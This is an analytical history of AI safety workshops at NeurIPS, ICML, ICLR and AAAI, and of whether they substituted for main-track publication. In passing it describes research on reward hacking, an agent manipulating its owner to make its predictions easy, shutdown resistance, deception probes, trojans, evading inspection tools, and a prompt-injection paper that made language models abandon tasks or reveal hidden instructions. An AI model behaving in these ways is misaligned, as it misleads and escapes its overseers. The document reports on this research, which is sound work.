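# Safety workshops at machine learning conferences as a substitute for main-track acceptance

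## How workshops differ from the main track at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while researchers in most other sciences rely on journals. The three most important general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), held each December, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in July, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in spring. Each has a main track, for which reviewers select full papers to be published in the proceedings. Each also hosts dozens of workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single subject, with their own organisers, calls for papers and reviewers.

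Since the late 2010s, much AI safety research has appeared first or only at safety workshops, especially research on alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Whether workshop acceptance has been a substitute for main-track acceptance depends on what each involves.

### From submission to proceedings

The main tracks are very large but still reject most submissions. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 7,896 main-track papers at NeurIPS that year, 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or just under 25%.

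Under the NeurIPS handbook for 2026, authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, excluding references and appendices, to OpenReview, a website that many conferences and workshops use to handle submissions. Reviewers, who are also anonymous, rate the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then tells the authors which objections matter most. The authors may reply in writing but may not revise the paper. After further discussion, the area chair makes a decision and goes through it with a senior colleague. An accepted paper may run to ten pages, is presented as a poster or a talk, and appears in the proceedings.

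ICML works in much the same way, with an eight-page limit, and publishes in the series *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. At ICLR, anyone can read the reviews while the discussion is still going on, and authors may revise their papers as they reply. After the decision, ICLR leaves every submission online, including rejected ones, with the reviews and the authors' names. NeurIPS and ICML make a rejected paper public only if its authors opt in. An outsider can therefore confirm that ICLR rejected a paper, but usually can't do so for the other two conferences.

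A main-track acceptance also matters outside the conference, though the evidence on jobs and grants is indirect. Hiring committees and funders seldom publish how they weigh a paper, but they can consult public rankings, which grade conferences. According to the listing *Conference Information*, NeurIPS has an A from the China Computer Federation and an A1 in Qualis, Brazil's ranking of academic venues. Some institutes also count main-track and workshop papers separately. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 110 papers at that year's NeurIPS, 94 in the main track and 16 in workshops.

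The clearest example is ICLR's rule for who qualifies as a reviewer for its 2027 meeting, which doesn't count workshop papers. To qualify, an author needs at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. Teams without a qualified author may still submit, but no one may be an author on more than one such paper. This limit would apply to a group of researchers who had published only at workshops.

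### What a workshop offers

To hold a workshop, a group of researchers, at most eight under the current rules, sends the conference a proposal with a subject, a list of speakers and a plan for the day. At NeurIPS, the workshop chairs appoint reviewers for the proposals and then jointly choose which proposals to accept; at ICML in 2026, the two chairs chose alone (ICML, 2026). Competition for the slots has grown, and NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs judge the plan for the meeting before any papers are submitted, and the conference's own referees never see those papers.

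Workshop organisers and the reviewers they recruit judge the papers. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues told organisers to find enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews, with no reviewer reading more than three papers. They barred organisers and their close associates, such as their doctoral students, from submitting to the organisers' own workshop. They suggested 29 August as the deadline for papers and required decisions by 29 September, while main-track authors that year waited twenty weeks for a decision.

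Page limits vary by workshop. *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, for example, took short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine, which is also the main-track limit. Accepted authors can expect to present a poster, and perhaps give a talk, to an audience working on the same problem.

Acceptance at a workshop does not give the author a formal publication. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that they do not appear in proceedings and their authors can usually still submit the work to a conference or journal. Zamzmi and colleagues let each workshop decide whether to post its accepted papers on OpenReview. For 2027, ICLR requires workshop organisers to make accepted papers public.

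The non-archival rule fits the purpose of workshops, which Zamzmi and colleagues described as informal "discussion of work in progress and future directions" and forming communities around a shared interest. ICML also wanted workshop topics to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. Under the NeurIPS guidance, workshops should not include papers that have already appeared at another machine learning conference, or any work from the main NeurIPS programme, even in an invited talk.

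ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR forbid authors to send one paper to two archival venues at the same time, but they exempt workshops without proceedings. Authors can therefore submit a paper to such a workshop while a conference is still reviewing it, a practice called concurrent submission. The organisers of *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, a workshop on what makes AI trustworthy, welcomed papers under review anywhere and papers that a philosophy venue had already accepted, but not papers already accepted at these three conferences or similar ones.

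A workshop acceptance gives a paper no explicit advantage in main-track review. NeurIPS tells reviewers who recognise a submission from a workshop not to mention the workshop in their review, because doing so could reveal the authors.

### Three relations between a workshop paper and a conference paper

A newcomer might ask when the conference version of a workshop paper is due. Jagielski answered a similar question from a student in an undated note, *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, and described three common cases.

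- **Early version.** The authors take preliminary work to a workshop and submit a full paper to a conference later. Jagielski considered this the most common case. The motive may be early feedback, or simply a reason to attend. The wait can be long: one of his own workshop papers from 2020 still had no full version online when he wrote.
- **Final resting place.** The authors stop at the workshop. Some are content with a good workshop. Others give up because conferences keep rejecting the paper, because a rival has published first, or because they work in industry and another round is not worth their time. Jagielski left one paper at this stage after the release of ChatGPT, which meant that it needed more experiments to interest a conference.
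- **Abridged copy.** A conference already has the paper, under review or accepted, and the authors show a shortened version at a workshop to reach a particular community.

Jagielski had machine learning privacy and security in mind, but expected the norms to hold in machine learning more broadly. His ordering is a personal impression, not based on counts. He also often saw abridged copies of papers at community-oriented workshops, so the NeurIPS ban on finished work is not a reliable guide to what workshops elsewhere present.

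One paper can end up in any of the three positions, depending on luck over a few weeks. In an invented example with real deadlines, a doctoral student in the spring of 2026 has a method for detecting when a language model has learned to get high grades without doing the task. By early May she has results on one small model, which is too little for the full paper due on 6 May under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*. The deadline for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, is two days later. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invites work at any stage. She submits a short paper, learns on 12 June that it has been accepted, and presents a poster in Seoul in July, where somebody points out a missing comparison. She runs the comparison in August and on 25 September submits a full paper to ICLR, which makes the workshop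 paper an early version.

If the experiments had gone faster, she could have met the NeurIPS deadline and sent a shortened version of the paper to the same workshop two days later. The poster in Seoul might look the same, but it would present an abridged copy of the conference paper. NeurIPS announces its decisions on 24 September. If it accepted her paper, anyone who later compared the dates would find a workshop paper from July and a conference paper from December, and might well conclude that she had expanded the first into the second, although she had submitted the conference paper before the workshop's call closed.

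On the slower path, the ICLR reviews arrive on 5 November and are lukewarm. A larger group posts a stronger result the same month, and ICLR rejects the paper on 16 December. She can take a job in industry and leave the Seoul version as the final one, or she can submit the rejected paper to an ICLR workshop, for which ICLR suggests a deadline of 1 February 2027, and present it in San Francisco at the end of April. If the workshop accepts the paper by its decision deadline of 26 February, this is substitution in the strict sense, because a workshop has accepted a paper that the main track of the same conference rejected. The term also covers work that authors never send to a main track because they expect a rejection.

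### Three claims to test

The idea that workshops were a substitute for main-track acceptance bundles together three claims, and the evidence for one can count against another.

The absorption claim is that workshops took in safety work that main tracks would not accept. The most direct evidence would be a paper that was publicly rejected from a main track and then accepted at a workshop, and ICLR's open records make it possible to find such papers. A single case proves little, because about three quarters of all submissions are rejected, and many rejected alignment papers would have been rejected whatever their subject. Supporting the claim requires showing either that safety papers are rejected more often than comparable work or that reviewers objected to the subject itself. Authors who never submitted because they expected rejection leave no record except their own testimony.

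There is some reason to suspect that main-track reviewers treated safety papers unfairly. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", though it does not name the subjects. Main-track papers from the same years as the workshop papers would count against this suspicion if they addressed closely matching questions. Main-track reviewers accepted work on robustness, which concerns models under attack or faced with unusual inputs, from early on, but that is little evidence of how they would have received a paper on deceptive AI or human extinction.

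**Workshops got the work noticed but marked it as second-tier.** Either half of this claim could be false on its own. If similar papers that were only posted online drew as many readers and citations, the workshops added no visibility. The claim about status depends on how people treat a workshop acceptance when they award jobs, grants or reviewing rights. ICLR's list of qualifying venues supports it, as does the 2025 decision by arXiv, the field's main preprint server, on how much workshop review counts. Evidence against it would be workshop papers that were never published elsewhere but that later researchers used and cited as heavily as conference papers.

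One claim is that workshops helped papers reach the main track. The share of workshop papers with a later main-track version overstates this effect, because it includes workshop papers that were only abridged copies of full papers. If the authors submitted to the conference before the workshop took place, feedback there cannot have shaped the submission. A full paper with experiments that the workshop version lacked would be better evidence, and the best would be an acknowledgement that someone at the workshop prompted those experiments. Even then, the paper might have reached the main track without the workshop, so the fair comparison is with similar papers whose authors skipped it. The claim would be weaker if few workshop papers had later main-track versions, or if they reached the main track no more often than those similar papers.

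Evidence that workshops are a stepping stone to the main track tends to weaken the claim that they absorb papers the main track won't accept. If most of a workshop's papers entered a main track within months, main-track reviewers were evidently willing to accept them, and the workshop was absorbing very few papers that had nowhere else to go. But a paper that was rejected several times and accepted years later, after its subject had become respectable, would support both claims.

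## The Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR 2019 and what came before it

Until 2018, ICLR had one general workshop track instead of workshops on particular subjects. In at least the last three years of that track, the conference offered places in it to some of the papers it had just rejected, which made the track a literal substitute for main-track acceptance for those papers.

### ICLR's workshop track, 2013 to 2018

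The workshop track dates from the first ICLR, in 2013. In its *Call for Papers*, ICLR asked for workshop papers of two or three pages on late-breaking developments, in the tradition of the older Snowbird Learning Workshop. Reviewers read these papers lightly, and authors could still publish the work elsewhere. The call had no provision for moving rejected conference papers to the workshop track. By 2015 the two tracks had separate poster sessions, and both included work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. The conference session included a paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explaining such examples, and a workshop session included one by Gu and Rigazio on networks that resist them.

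By 2016, a paper rejected from ICLR's conference track could still be invited to its workshop track. In its *Call for Papers (Main Track)* (2015), ICLR said the chairs would accept each conference submission, invite it to the workshop track, or reject it from both. Invited papers remained non-archival. For 2017, ICLR's *Conference Track* call added a criterion, promising invitations to some rejected papers "that distinguish themselves for their originality". Authors could also submit an abstract of up to three pages directly to the workshop track. ICLR's *Workshop Track* call favoured late-breaking developments, "very novel ideas and position papers". In 2018, the track's last year, ICLR did not review invited papers again.

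In both 2017 and 2018, roughly one in six of the papers that ICLR turned down for the conference received an invitation to the workshop track. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview* counts 490 conference submissions, of which ICLR accepted 198, sent 47 to the workshop track and rejected 245 outright. Its *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* counts 337 papers accepted, 90 sent to the workshop track and 496 rejected.

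NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called, tried a looser approach in 2016. Its programme chairs, Ulrike von Luxburg and Isabelle Guyon, had accepted fewer than 600 of nearly 2,500 submissions and thought the process had inevitably missed some "hidden gems". *Salon des Refusés* (2016), a web page listing the exhibits, describes how they invited researchers whose papers had been rejected to show their work in an exhibition. These researchers chose whether to take part, so a place in the exhibition carried no endorsement, whereas an ICLR invitation carried a limited one because the conference had selected the paper from among its rejections.

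### Two papers that went through the track

One of the redirected papers is now among the best known in its field. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples still work when the attacker can't feed data directly into the model. They printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier, which still misclassified many of them. They first submitted the paper to the main track of ICLR 2017, and one version has the heading of a conference submission under review. ICLR then sent it to the workshop track.

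Readers had already taken more interest in the paper by Kurakin and colleagues than that decision would suggest. In March 2017 Andrej Karpathy, who ran the preprint-sorting website arxiv-sanity, compared ICLR's decisions with the number of users who had saved each paper. In his figures, which Tencent Cloud (2018) republished in Chinese, 60 users had saved this paper, the most for any redirected paper he could match. Only one of the ten matched papers that ICLR had chosen for talks had more. Saves are a rough measure of interest, and Karpathy warned that famous authors and mentions on Twitter bring in readers. The safety researcher Krakovna (2017), who attended the conference, began her account of attacks in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* with the paper's finding that they now survived printing and photographing, and pointed to the danger for self-driving cars.

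The paper never appeared in a main track, but it was republished in 2018 as a chapter in Roman Yampolskiy's collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. Reviewers probably did not object to its subject, because ICLR accepted another paper by the same three authors in 2017, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, along with others on detecting adversarial inputs and on attacks that transfer between models.

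The second paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), proposed a way to find out what information a neural network holds at each layer. The method leaves the trained network unchanged. It takes the features that one layer computes for a set of images and trains a simple linear classifier, the "probe", to predict the images' labels from those features alone. If the probe does well, the features at that layer already separate the classes. Repeating this for each layer shows where in the network the separation develops. Linear probes have since become a standard tool in interpretability research, and safety researchers use them to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

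According to Karpathy's list, ICLR rejected this paper without inviting it to the workshop track. Yet dblp's *5th ICLR 2017* (2017), a bibliographic index of the workshop track, lists it as accepted. Its authors most likely applied again with a short abstract, since ICLR announced its conference decisions on 3 February and took workshop abstracts until 17 February. A paper on neural combinatorial optimisation shows the same pattern. If this explanation is right, the count of 47 invitations understates how many rejected papers ended up in the workshop track.

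Both cases suggest that a workshop paper can still be widely read, though the authors included Ian Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio, whose work would have found readers anywhere. An unknown student's paper would be a better test. The track's record of absorbing safety work is more mixed. Of the roughly 110 papers in the 2017 index, at least nine have titles about adversarial attacks or defences, so the track took in a good deal of robustness work. Alignment is almost absent. The nearest title concerns learning rewards for imitation from perception, which is technically related to the problem of specifying what people want. The track asked for position papers and unvalidated new ideas, which should have suited alignment researchers well, so their near absence suggests that few of them were submitting to ICLR in any form.

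### The first safety workshops, 2016 and 2017

NIPS already let workshop organisers choose their own subjects, and safety researchers used the opportunity. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a 2016 NIPS workshop, presented safety as a branch of reliability engineering, with self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as its examples. Its four themes were robustness to adversaries, corrupted data and changed conditions; awareness, meaning that a system can detect when conditions have changed or when its confidence is misplaced; adaptation to new situations or objectives; and monitoring. The organisers wanted assurances that would hold "especially as systems scale in autonomy and complexity", which left room for people worried about much more advanced systems without requiring others to share the worry.

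The following year NIPS hosted a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence. The new name reflected a different subject. A reliable system keeps doing its assigned job when conditions change, while the alignment problem is that the assigned job may not be what people wanted. A delivery robot that never falls over is reliable, but it is misaligned if it takes the shortest route through flower beds because nobody told it to avoid them. By then, main-track reviewers could judge reliability papers using established methods and benchmarks, but they had fewer agreed ways to judge alignment papers. A workshop whose organisers chose reviewers suited to the subject was therefore more useful to alignment researchers than to people working on robustness.

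### Safe ML 2019

ICLR replaced its single workshop track with separate workshops in 2019. In its *Call For Workshop Proposals*, it described these as informal gatherings of people with similar interests and asked above all for new topics. Its suggested topics included interpretability, fairness and governance, but not safety. Safe Machine Learning, or Safe ML, was nevertheless one of the first of these workshops. It took place in New Orleans on 6 May 2019 and drew around 100 people. Most of what follows comes from the *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), which Victoria Krakovna, one of the organisers, published that June.

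One of the workshop's main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety, who seldom met. Near-term research studies the failures of existing systems, such as a vision model that an attacker can fool, while long-term research studies problems that researchers expect to become serious as AI systems grow more capable. The description in ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* also included the aim of making the ICLR community more aware that a positive impact on society "does not come for free".

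To give both groups a place, the organisers divided the field into three areas, following a 2018 taxonomy by Ortega and colleagues.

- Specification means defining what the system is for. It covers reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, as well as side effects, learning people's preferences, and fairness.
- Robustness means designing a system to withstand disturbances. It includes verification, worst-case behaviour, adaptation to new conditions, and exploring without causing a catastrophe.
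- Assurance means monitoring and controlling the system's activity, through interpretability, privacy and the ability to interrupt it.

Each area mixed near-term and long-term topics. Fairness in lending decisions and reward hacking by a future agent both counted as specification problems, and research on whether a system would resist being switched off was grouped with privacy. A 2019 ICML tutorial, *Safe Machine Learning*, used the same three headings. Tutorials are part of a conference's official programme, so by then at least one large conference was willing to teach the subject, whatever its reviewers thought of individual papers.

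Each area had one invited talk and one talk on an accepted paper. Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke on formalising value alignment, Goodfellow on defences against adversarial examples, and Cynthia Rudin on why an interpretable model need not be less accurate. Goodfellow urged researchers to look beyond the usual threat model, in which an attacker may change each image only by a small, bounded amount.

The main conclusion of the panel on overlaps between areas was that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem. The panel also connected adversarial robustness to alignment. An agent trained to maximise a reward may game it by finding errors in the reward function, much as an attacker finds inputs that fool a classifier. On this view, methods for making classifiers robust could also help make rewards robust. One panellist cautioned, however, that similar problems may need different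 solutions, and that a fix good enough for current systems might not generalise to alignment.

### Why adversarial examples dominated

The organisers accepted 35 papers, and the two halves of the field were far from equal.

| Subject | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
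| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Krakovna attributed the imbalance to what authors submitted. Half of the near-term submissions concerned adversarial examples, as did 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted, so review left their share almost unchanged. The reviewers apparently included people who worked on alignment. The home page of the SafeML ICLR 2019 Workshop has a long list of names, which seems to be the list of reviewers, that includes the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Rohin Shah as well as specialists in attacks such as Nicholas Carlini.

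The submissions were probably so lopsided because it was easier to produce a four-page experimental paper by the March deadline on adversarial examples than on alignment. Adversarial examples had had a following at ICLR since at least 2015, and a student could start with a standard image dataset, a known attack and a published result to improve on. Alignment offered much less of this, and researchers still lacked a shared test. The workshop's panel on research priorities asked for complex environments in which to test alignment, such as one where an agent has to build new structures in the game Minecraft without touching existing ones.

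This matters for the absorption claim because the largest group of papers at Safe ML was on the safety topic that main tracks accepted most readily. Some of the 14 may have been recent rejections, and others may have been under review elsewhere, since the workshop allowed parallel submission. Either way, they had a realistic prospect of main-track publication, so the workshop could have been the only plausible venue for at most a handful of papers.

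### The five alignment papers

The organisers gave alignment a larger share of the talks than its number of papers required. David Krueger presented one of the five papers in the specification slot, so alignment had one of the three talks on accepted papers. His paper, written with several co-authors, was about agents that change their circumstances to make their task easier. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early every morning, when the answer is easy to guess. Their experiments showed that meta-learning, in which one training process tunes another, can reward this behaviour, and they demonstrated a way to avoid it.

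Ryan Carey tested quantilization, a proposal for making agents less extreme. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best few per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a human demonstrator, might take, instead of taking the action with the highest expected reward. Carey altered three standard environments so that the reward given to the agent differed from the true reward. The quantilizer did not exploit the difference and earned more true reward than either a normal reinforcement learner or an agent that only imitated.

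Vanessa Kosoy's theoretical paper dealt with traps, mistakes after which an agent keeps losing reward for ever. Most learning guarantees assume that agents can recover from their mistakes. Her algorithm hands some decisions to an outside adviser while it learns which actions are safe. She proved that its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

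Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a limited number of small grid worlds and counted how often the agents met a catastrophe in new ones. Combining several models led to fewer catastrophes, and so did a separate classifier trained to recognise and block catastrophic actions, though each lowered the agent's performance by a different amount. In the fifth paper, which contained no machine learning, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private firms competing under government oversight.

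Safe ML put accepted papers on its website but had no formal proceedings, so acceptance did not give any of the five authors or teams a formal publication. Krueger and two co-authors posted a longer version of their paper in 2020 as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Hadfield and Clark expanded their proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper for readers in law and policy. The papers by Carey, Kosoy and Kenton seem to have appeared only at the workshop and as preprints. None of the five appears to have reached the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

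On this evidence, Safe ML was the final venue for most of its alignment papers. It is harder to say whether the workshop was a substitute for main-track acceptance. Main-track reviewers had no reason to see a proposal for regulatory markets, and an author may stop at a workshop because the next project looks more interesting. The workshop's effect on visibility is also uncertain. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest that Shah wrote for people already in the field, summarised the papers by Kosoy and by Clark and Hadfield. Those readers would probably have heard of the work without the workshop. The New Orleans meeting added an audience of machine learning researchers who did not read the newsletter.

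### SafeAI, a workshop with proceedings

Another series of safety workshops began a few months before Safe ML and took the opposite approach to publication. SafeAI first met in Honolulu in January 2019, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large meeting that covers AI beyond machine learning. According to EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, the organisers wanted to consider AI alongside safety engineering, ethics and law. They accepted position papers of two to four pages and technical papers of six to eight pages, about the length of a conference paper. The programme, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published, included a keynote from the American defence research agency DARPA on assured autonomy, a paper on the side effects of planning, and a talk by Goodfellow on adversarial robustness.

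SafeAI published its papers in *CEUR Workshop Proceedings*, a free online series for computer science workshops. The 2022 volume has 26 entries in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022), counting posters and special sessions. Only two have titles about adversarial attacks or robustness, while safe reinforcement learning has its own session and several posters. Others concern uncertainty estimates, testing, and legal responsibility for an AI system's side effects. This list is from three years after Safe ML's, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the view that the large number of papers on adversarial examples in New Orleans came from the community around ICLR, since a call for safety papers does not attract so many everywhere.

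The proceedings gave each paper a permanent citation, which matters to an author whose university counts publications, but they added little other standing. SafeAI's 2022 *Best Paper Award* went to He, León and Belardinelli for a method of keeping reinforcement learners away from unsafe actions, after the programme committee scored the candidates and the workshop chairs voted. But the prize recognises a paper's rank within the workshop and did not depend on the CEUR volume. Being listed in an index is not much of an advantage either, because dblp also lists ICLR's 2017 workshop track, whose papers could be published again. ICLR's rule on qualified reviewers for 2027 leaves out workshop papers, including those published in proceedings.

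Publishing in the proceedings also made it harder to submit the work to a main track. ICLR's 2017 policy on dual submission exempted workshop papers only if the workshop had no proceedings, and the large machine learning conferences still apply that rule. A researcher with a SafeAI paper would have had to write a substantially different one for a main track, whereas Carey or Kosoy could have submitted the Safe ML version unchanged. An archival workshop therefore suits people who don't plan to take the work further, including safety engineers who never aimed for NeurIPS. For a doctoral student who hopes to turn a short paper into a conference paper, being free to resubmit it matters more than the citation.

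## The NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning safety

NeurIPS hosted the *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* on 9 December 2022, three and a half years after Safe ML. The workshop lists 133 posters, compared with 35 papers at Safe ML. The organisers were Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Krakovna had also helped to organise Safe ML. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that gave out the workshop's prizes and later commissioned an estimate of what the event had achieved.

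The programme lasted seven hours and had six invited talks. Sharon Li spoke about models facing changed data and Bo Li about trustworthy machine learning. Dorsa Sadigh discussed aligning robots' representations with those of humans, and David Krueger, who had presented one of the alignment papers at Safe ML, discussed why specifications fail. David Bau spoke about editing what a model knows, and Sam Bowman gave an introduction called "What's the deal with AI safety?". Accepted papers had no scheduled talks and shared two 45-minute poster sessions, so an average poster probably got little attention on the day.

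### The four areas

The organisers divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The division came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a list of research problems that three of the five organisers had helped to write. The paper called the fourth area "external safety".

Robustness and alignment had their usual meanings. Monitoring covered detecting anomalies and malicious use, and discovering unexpected model capabilities. Systemic safety meant using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI systems, for example by defending against cyberattacks or helping officials make better decisions.

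In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) related the areas to a formula from safety engineering, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. They wrote that in AI, alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety affects all three.

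Safe ML's three headings had covered many of the same topics, with "specification" in place of "alignment" and "assurance" in place of "monitoring". Both sets of headings brought together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The 2022 organisers went further by offering near-term safety researchers money for writing about long-term concerns.

### Existential risk in the call for papers

Announcing the workshop on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, wrote that to the organisers' knowledge it was the first at a top machine learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". X-risks, or existential risks, are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The claim is plausible if "explicitly" is read strictly. The organisers of the 2016 NIPS workshop had left room for such worries without naming them, and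 Safe ML had treated long-term safety as half of its subject.

How explicitly the organisers mentioned existential risk depended on the audience. The description on the conference's website mentions "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but not existential ones. The ML Safety Newsletter, written for machine learning researchers, referred to "catastrophic or existential risks". The forum post, written for readers who mostly accepted the concern already, used "x-risks" throughout and explained what an academic workshop is. None of the 133 poster titles mentions existential risk. One contains the word "catastrophic", in the phrase "catastrophic forgetting", which means a neural network's tendency to lose old skills when it learns new ones.

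The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. According to the forum post, these explanations had to engage with existing arguments for existential risks or with strategies for reducing them. The deadline was 30 September. Prizes were popular among safety funders that year. The same issue of the newsletter advertised five other competitions, including one with $625,000 for using machine learning to forecast world events.

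### What an existential risk analysis contained

The announcement prescribed no format, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had designed a fifteen-item questionnaire for this purpose, the "x-risk sheet". In the first part, authors explain how their work might make advanced AI safer. They name the hazards it reduces directly and the factors it affects indirectly, such as the cost of adding safety features or developers' attitudes, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They then tick boxes for possible weaknesses, including reliance on strong assumptions or human supervision, and conflict with a system's usefulness or profitability.

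The second part concerns the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy and reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that a researcher can raise a safety score just by building a more capable model, and that greater capability may help or harm safety overall. They therefore asked authors to show that their work improves safety more than capability. For experiments, they advised measuring both, for example by reporting how well a method detects anomalies and how it affects accuracy on a standard image dataset. Authors must also name a way their work could bring existential risk closer.

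One of the completed examples covers a well-known robustness paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose method trains a network on the small changes to each input that do the most damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika connected it to existential risk using an analogy from a panel at Safe ML, which had compared attacks on classifiers to flawed rewards. By that analogy, training that hardens a classifier might also help harden the objectives people give to advanced AI. They conceded that the paper's way of measuring small changes may be irrelevant to those objectives. They judged the method good for the balance between safety and capabilities because it lowers ordinary accuracy. That loss of accuracy also counts against the method under competitive pressure, since companies would rather not accept it. In 2022, robustness researchers could earn money for writing this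 kind of argument about a paper.

The prize was meant to change how researchers thought about their work more than what they submitted. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that one reason a problem may be neglected is that it "is not thought respectable or serious", and they hoped research would make safety concerns normal. An appendix on human extinction in an otherwise ordinary paper could help with that. In its later estimate, CAIS did not expect the workshop to lead authors to submit much more relevant research. It hoped that writing the analysis and the other effects of taking part would slightly shift what they studied afterwards.

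Paying for explanations has an obvious weakness. The adversarial training example shows that someone can write a respectable analysis for a finished paper without changing any experiments, and in that case, people other than the paper's authors wrote it. A researcher could do the same to win a prize and then return to their previous topic. The item that requires authors to argue against their own work gives some protection against special pleading, but it doesn't screen out authors who are indifferent to safety.

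The best-paper awards had a more visible effect on one winner, the software company AE Studio. According to its *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, the workshop accepted over one hundred papers and gave ten of them awards, worth $5,000 each if the organisers split the money equally. AE Studio won in the adversarial robustness category for a paper showing that simple typed text could make a language model abandon its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. The company's blog post opens with "a fancy award at a highfalutin' ML conference (NeurIPS 2022)" and mentions the workshop only later. A workshop prize could bring the prestige of the whole conference with potential clients, but it would be less likely to impress a hiring committee that knows the difference.

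### Sorting the 133 posters

The table sorts the posters by title alone, placing each in the area whose problems its title names, following the list in Hendrycks and Mazeika. Robustness includes attacks. Monitoring includes anomaly detection, uncertainty, transparency and trojans, which are hidden behaviours that certain inputs trigger. Alignment includes honesty, moral decisions, clarifying values, and power aversion, meaning that a system does not seek power. Systemic safety includes cyberdefence, cooperation and better collective reasoning.

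Their list does not cover every title, so titles about changed conditions or poisoned training data also count as robustness, titles about diagnosing model failures as monitoring, and titles about rewards, side effects or human feedback as alignment. A title that fits both robustness and another area counts as robustness, and one that fits both monitoring and alignment counts as alignment.

| Area | Posters | Share |
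|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 53 | 40% |
| Monitoring | 25 | 19% |
| Alignment | 24 | 18% |
| Systemic safety | 4 | 3% |
| No clear area | 27 | 20% |

Of the 27 posters with no clear area, six are about privacy, data deletion or auditing, four are about bias, and four are about keeping a learning system within stated safety limits. The other 13 have titles about machine learning in general, such as *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, which is about two puzzles in how networks learn.

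Sorting by title misplaces some papers. *Adversarial Attacks on Feature Visualization Methods* is counted under robustness because its title begins with "Adversarial Attacks". But according to the newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety MLAISU W49*, published on the day of the workshop, it shows how a network could be altered to defeat a tool for inspecting it, which is a monitoring problem. Two of the four posters under systemic safety are there only because they apply safety engineering to the social harms of AI. Of the other two, one is on evaluating anti-malware tools and the other is on detecting betrayal among cooperating agents.

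Doubtful cases affect the alignment count most. Five of the 24 alignment papers are marginal, including one on steering language models with automatically written prompts and one on whether such models can follow instructions. Excluding these five leaves 19, or about 14%. A broader rule could add seven posters, including the four on safety limits, for a total of 31, or 23%.

In 2019, five of the 35 papers were on alignment, also one in seven. Alignment's share was unchanged by 2022 on the strict count and had risen by about nine percentage points on the generous one. The comparison is rough, because Krakovna was an organiser and could draw on the 2019 papers' contents when sorting them. The increase in the number of alignment papers is clearer, with roughly four to six times as many at the 2022 workshop.

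Of the 24 papers, six have "reward" in the title and four are about side effects. Skalse and Abate argued that some goals, such as always remaining able to return to the starting point, cannot be expressed as maximising a numerical reward. Parrish and colleagues tested debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which opposing arguments help a person judge an answer. They found that two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. Negative results like this are useful to the field, but conferences in many sciences are reluctant to publish them.

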